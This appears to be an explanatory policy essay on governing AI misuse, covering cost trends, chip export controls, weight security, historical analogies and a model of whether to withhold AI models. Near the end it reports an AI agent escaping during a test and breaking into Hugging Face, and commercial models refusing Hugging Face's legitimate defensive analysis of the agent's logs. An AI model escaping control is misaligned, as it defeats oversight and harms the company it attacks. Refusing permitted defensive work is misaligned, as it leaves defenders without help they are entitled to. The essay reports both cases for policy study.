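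Training costs fall more slowly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods halve the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months, a reduction of about 2.8-fold a year. The computing power that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two and a half years, or grown about 1.3-fold a year. Together, these trends cut the cost of training a model to a given performance by a factor of about 3.7 a year.

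| Size of the cost barrier | Running a model (13-fold a year) | Training a model (3.7-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 months | 6 months |
| 10-fold | 11 months | 21 months |
| 1,000-fold | 2.7 years | 5.2 years |

Both rates are uncertain. Ho and colleagues' range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which would make the 1,000-fold training barrier last from 3.6 to 8 years. Their data end in 2023, and progress has probably sped up since. Running costs vary a lot between tasks. In Epoch AI's example, the cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. At that rate, which is at least 80-fold a year, a 1,000-fold barrier would last less than 19 months.

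The table also gives a rough idea of how much smuggling could weaken the chip controls. If a Chinese developer could buy as many smuggled chips as it wanted at a 50% premium, falling costs would cancel out the premium in less than four months. The controls have a larger effect than this because developers can't get enough chips at any price, and a large data centre full of smuggled chips is hard to hide.

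These calculations concern a fixed ability, such as writing a particular kind of exploit. They don't imply that Chinese developers will catch up with American ones in five years, because the American companies benefit from the same falling costs and have more chips. A chip control could keep a rival a year behind indefinitely and still give only a few years' protection against any single dangerous ability.

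## Whether the record carries over to frontier AI

People who expect controls on frontier AI to fail often argue from precedent. In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, the security engineer Muffett cites the source code of the Unix operating system, cryptography, and copied music and films. He was responding to the RAND Corporation's advice on protecting model weights from theft. He thought the advice would suit a company's staff records but would be useless for frontier models, and that protecting weights would matter less as models improved.

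### Unix, Linux and model weights

Muffett considers Unix the closest match to AI. AT&T owned it, and from about 1975 universities could study its source code only under strict licences, which they largely ignored. Programmers passed the code around and gained status from having it. Around 1995 Linux, a free system that worked like Unix, became good enough to replace it, and most commercial versions of Unix later died out or survived only in niches. Muffett concludes that companies win by giving their work away and staying ahead, and that those who rely on politicians and lawyers to protect a lead will lose it.

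By these dates, AT&T's restrictions lasted about twenty years. They stopped mattering because other people wrote a replacement, which could have happened even if nobody had leaked the code. The Unix case is therefore better evidence about reinvention than about theft. The dispute was also about who makes money, whereas RAND was worried about misuse as well.

Mark Zuckerberg has used the success of Linux to argue for open models. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) argues that the comparison only partly fits. Anyone with the Linux source code can rewrite any part of it, and companies such as Intel and AMD send improvements back to the main project. Someone who has only a model's weights can adjust the model, but can't retrain it from scratch or change its basic design without the training data. Nobody outside Meta could have used the weights of Llama 2 to build Llama 3.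 A stolen model therefore falls behind newer ones. This protects the developer's lead more than it protects the public, since a model that can help with an attack today will still be able to do so in five years.

Muffett's most striking evidence is how fast models spread. Less than two years after the first leak of a big company's model, hobbyists were running a model with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers. But a computer that cheap can run a model that size only slowly or after heavy compression. Open models have also grown since then. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and that the company recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. A given ability gets cheaper every year, but the newest open model may be harder for an individual to run than the last one.

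### The six premises applied to AI

How well the usual premises hold depends on whether a rule covers weights that anyone can download, models that stay on a developer's servers, or the training of new models.

| Premise | Published weights | Hosted models | Training a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies cannot be recalled | True | False, unless someone steals the weights | True of published methods |
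| Other countries will supply it | True | True after some months | True of China, though chip controls probably slow it |
| Users will evade the rules | True | Partly true, until the developer closes the account | Partly true, through smuggled or rented chips |
| Anyone can do it at home | True of small models | False | False |
| The skill is becoming common | True, since running a model takes little skill | True, but the developer can still refuse a customer | Partly true |
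| Someone will do it anyway | True, since several companies already publish | True, but few companies can | True, but few companies can |

For published weights, the old argument applies almost completely, apart from the friction that rules on hosting companies can add.

The argument is much weaker for hosted models because it relies mainly on other suppliers catching up, so its strength depends on how long they take. According to Commey, the UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models did about as well on cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Switching off a hosted model therefore delays access to similar capabilities by about half a year.

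Training a frontier model still takes resources that few organisations have. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, doubts that this makes export controls worthwhile, and cites a study of American restrictions on sales to China that began in 2007. Imports of the targeted goods fell at first, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the restricted technologies. Stout concludes that export controls gain time at best. This doesn't support the claim that controls have no effect, but it does raise the questions of how much time they gain and how people use it.

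### Physical and non-physical assets

Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that physical things are far easier to govern than software or knowledge. With nuclear weapons, governments concentrated on materials, tests and missiles rather than secrets, but with encryption they had nothing similar to control. Vermeer treats the history of encryption as a cautionary tale and advises policymakers to be wary of any rule that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

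Vermeer and Muffett largely agree about published weights. But Vermeer's warning is about policing everyone's copies, and a developer can accept it and still guard its own weights. Vermeer also objects to the encryption controls because they set national security against the economy and made officials lose the trust of the companies and researchers whose help they needed.

Vermeer recommends different models of governance depending on how AI turns out. If AI is very dangerous and needs scarce, traceable equipment, something like the nuclear system could work. If it poses little risk, governments can leave most decisions to the private sector, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but easy to build, Vermeer prefers the approach scientists took to genetic engineering in the 1970s, when a fairly small community agreed on what was unsafe and paused until it had rules. AI developers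 have shown much less agreement. A 2023 proposal for a pause had no effect even on many of the people who signed it.

Because costs fall so quickly, these futures may happen one after another. Rules modelled on nuclear controls would work for a dangerous ability at first, then gradually become ineffective.

The nuclear comparison is popular with people who want strict controls. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on it. Critics object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that differences can be informative too, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy won't work for AI.

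The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body, but the Soviet government saw it as an attempt to preserve the American lead and rejected it. The Chinese government would probably react the same way to an AI agreement that kept American companies ahead. Still, Hatz selected works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so Hatz's review can't show how often the comparison misleads people.

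### Whether weights are speech

Opponents of controls on weights have also used the cryptographers' legal argument. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others warned the US government that restricting the publication of weights might violate the First Amendment, because courts had treated source code as speech.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from source code, which programmers write partly for other people to read. Even an expert can't understand a model's weights by reading billions of numbers, and people share them mainly so that a computer can run the model. Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. Someone might publish weights as a protest, or a rule that stopped people from using a model at all could violate their rights, much as a ban on a video game would.

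Even if weights were speech, the government could sometimes restrict them. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that code for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it. The 2026 ruling on gun files, which made protection depend partly on what code does, also fits Rozenshtein's view. No court seems to have ruled on weights themselves.

Ordinary statutes may be a bigger obstacle. As Stout points out, US export rules generally don't cover freely published software, and the main emergency-powers law exempts informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Adding a Chinese company to the government's trade blacklist would restrict what Americans could send it but wouldn't stop them from downloading its models. Congress could close these gaps, though it can't override the First Amendment.

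### Non-proliferation or resilience

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other malicious users indefinitely. Toner, who argues against this approach in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains their reasoning that advanced models may help people attack power grids or create new diseases, that enough people would want to try, and that one success could kill thousands or millions. Hendrycks and his co-authors would track advanced chips, secure the weights of models that people could misuse, and build safeguards into the models. They have a separate plan for rivalry between great powers, which relies on each country's ability to sabotage another's attempt to dominate AI.

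Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, agrees about the danger but not the proposed remedy. A government can monitor the most advanced models by watching a few enormous computing clusters, because staying at the frontier keeps getting more expensive. But a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, and the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking until anyone with a large plot of land had enough in the soil. Inspectors would have to search almost everywhere and would still miss some.

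Toner would instead treat the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the first widely available one as an "adaptation buffer". In that time, governments could screen DNA orders, develop vaccines, stockpile protective equipment and help power and water companies improve their security. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an ability that has already spread to a given extent. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to controls, which become less feasible as more developers build advanced AI.

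The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more hostile to non-proliferation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread, that rich countries can easily afford to train models, and that criminals will ignore licensing rules. They also think non-proliferation makes society fragile. If governments rely on keeping models scarce, a single leak removes their main defence. If most products use the same few models, a flaw in one model affects every product that uses it, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

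Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Most of the measures they recommend, such as early-warning systems and help for defenders who want to use AI, would be useful under almost any view of the future. They also cautiously favour open models, though they admit these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Toner makes a similar exception for AI systems that escape human control, and is much less confident that society could adapt to them.

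Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), offers a more encouraging precedent than nuclear weapons. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find security flaws on a scale no human could match. The tools mostly helped defenders, who had better access to the systems they were testing. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers had the advantage for a while when the internet was new, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

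The concession is awkward for them because they also expect most organisations to adopt AI slowly. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may need years to replace old software. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. If it spreads quickly, defenders may adopt it sooner, but they will also have less time before the next dangerous ability appears.

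Training a frontier model still depends on scarce chips, so Narayanan and Kapoor also go too far when they write that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Their claim is roughly true of running a finished model.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. When Toner pressed supporters of non-proliferation, many wanted to delay open releases by only a year or two, which she also supports. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, though they expect non-proliferation to gain a few months at most. The two sides disagree more about what happens afterwards. Keeping a given capability from spreading for decades would require increasingly intrusive controls, while relying on resilience requires defences to be ready in time, and Toner admits they might not be. Governments have so far invested little in resilience. Narayanan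 and Kapoor think this is partly because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can act alone to restrict an AI company.

### Whom withholding delays

Withholding a model also delays people who would use it for defence. Commey built a mathematical model of this trade-off with three groups: sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals; opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get; and defenders.

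When a developer withholds its model, sophisticated attackers and defenders look for a substitute, such as stolen weights or a rival's model. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant rate λ. The chance that a group has one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), and the average wait is 1/λ years. Publishing the model helps a group only if the group would otherwise lack a substitute, so publication adds *q* × e^(−λ*t*) to the group's expected ability, where *q* is the model's usefulness to that group.

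In Commey's main example, sophisticated attackers take an average of about 13 months to find a substitute for the model (λ = 0.95), and defenders take about 17 months (λ = 0.7). After a year, the attackers have a 61% chance of having a substitute and the defenders a 50% chance. If the model were equally useful to both, publication would therefore add more to the defenders' ability (0.50*q*) than to the attackers' (0.39*q*). The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than the attackers do. Opportunistic attackers rarely find a substitute, so they gain nearly the full value of a published model.

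Commey compares four policies: keeping the model hosted, giving selected defenders early access before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with almost none. Each policy's score is its benefits minus the harm from attacks and a one-time loss, which is larger for publication because publication is irreversible.

Keeping the model hosted works best when opportunistic misuse would be severe and sophisticated attackers would be slow to find substitutes. Publishing it with safeguards tends to work best when misuse would be moderate, attackers would soon have a substitute, and many independent defenders would put the model to good use. The safeguards may deter casual users, though experts can remove them.

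Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publication with safeguards came first in 44%, early access in 31% and hosting in 18%. Commey warns against reading these shares as probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges chosen. With wider ranges, publication with safeguards came first in 33% and hosting in 32%.

Nobody has measured six of the quantities that the model needs:

- how long sophisticated attackers take to find an adequate substitute
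- how long defenders take to find one
- how long defenders then need to turn access into working protection
- how many attackers only publication would enable, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra defence wider access produces, and whether a model helps attackers or defenders more
- how often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work

One good example of such a refusal followed a July 2026 OpenAI test, during which an AI agent escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face wanted to analyse more than 17,000 of the agent's recorded actions, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack code. Hugging Face completed the analysis by running the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers.

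Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. They often won't, because both can download a comparable model the day a Chinese company publishes it. Withholding the original would then delay both groups about equally, unless one lacks the computers or skill to run the substitute.

### When a year or two is worth having

A head start for defenders is useful only if they finish their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the model. If defenders complete this work at a rate μ and the developer waits τ years, Commey's formula for the chance of success is

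P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The table applies it to fast and slow groups.

| Defenders' average time to deploy protection | Attackers' average time to find a substitute | 3-month head start | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 13 months | 42% | 70% | 72% |
| 5 months | 3 months | 31% | 38% | 38% |
| 2 years | 13 months | 10% | 26% | 33% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 8% | 11% | 11% |

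A second year adds little in any row. Slow defenders facing slow attackers would gain far more by cutting their own deployment time to five months than by getting another year.

Whether a 70% chance is good enough depends on the harm, as in the earlier example of 100 would-be attackers. It is well worth having against ordinary cybercrime but far too low against a pandemic.

Delay alone does little about that kind of risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a widely available ability creates a 5% chance of catastrophe each year, and that defences which take two years to build would cut this to 1%. If nobody builds them, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 20 years is 64%, and a two-year delay lowers it only to 60%. If people start building them immediately, the chance is 25% without the delay and 17% with it.

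A delay of a year or two is therefore most valuable to people who already have a plan and the means to carry it out. For example, software companies with early access can repair flaws in their products, though a hospital is safer only once it installs the repairs. The new American rules on DNA screening take full effect in October 2027, so even a one-year delay starting in late 2026 would last until then. Developing a new vaccine could easily take longer than the delay.

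Delaying a model's release helps much less against a government that already has a comparable model. Commey points out that withholding the model then leaves that government's abilities unchanged and may deprive defenders of a useful tool, though it can still prevent misuse by others. The developer may still gain from withholding it, because it keeps its subscribers whether or not anyone builds defences. Commey would therefore tie early access to specific results, such as tested patches and the number of systems they protect.
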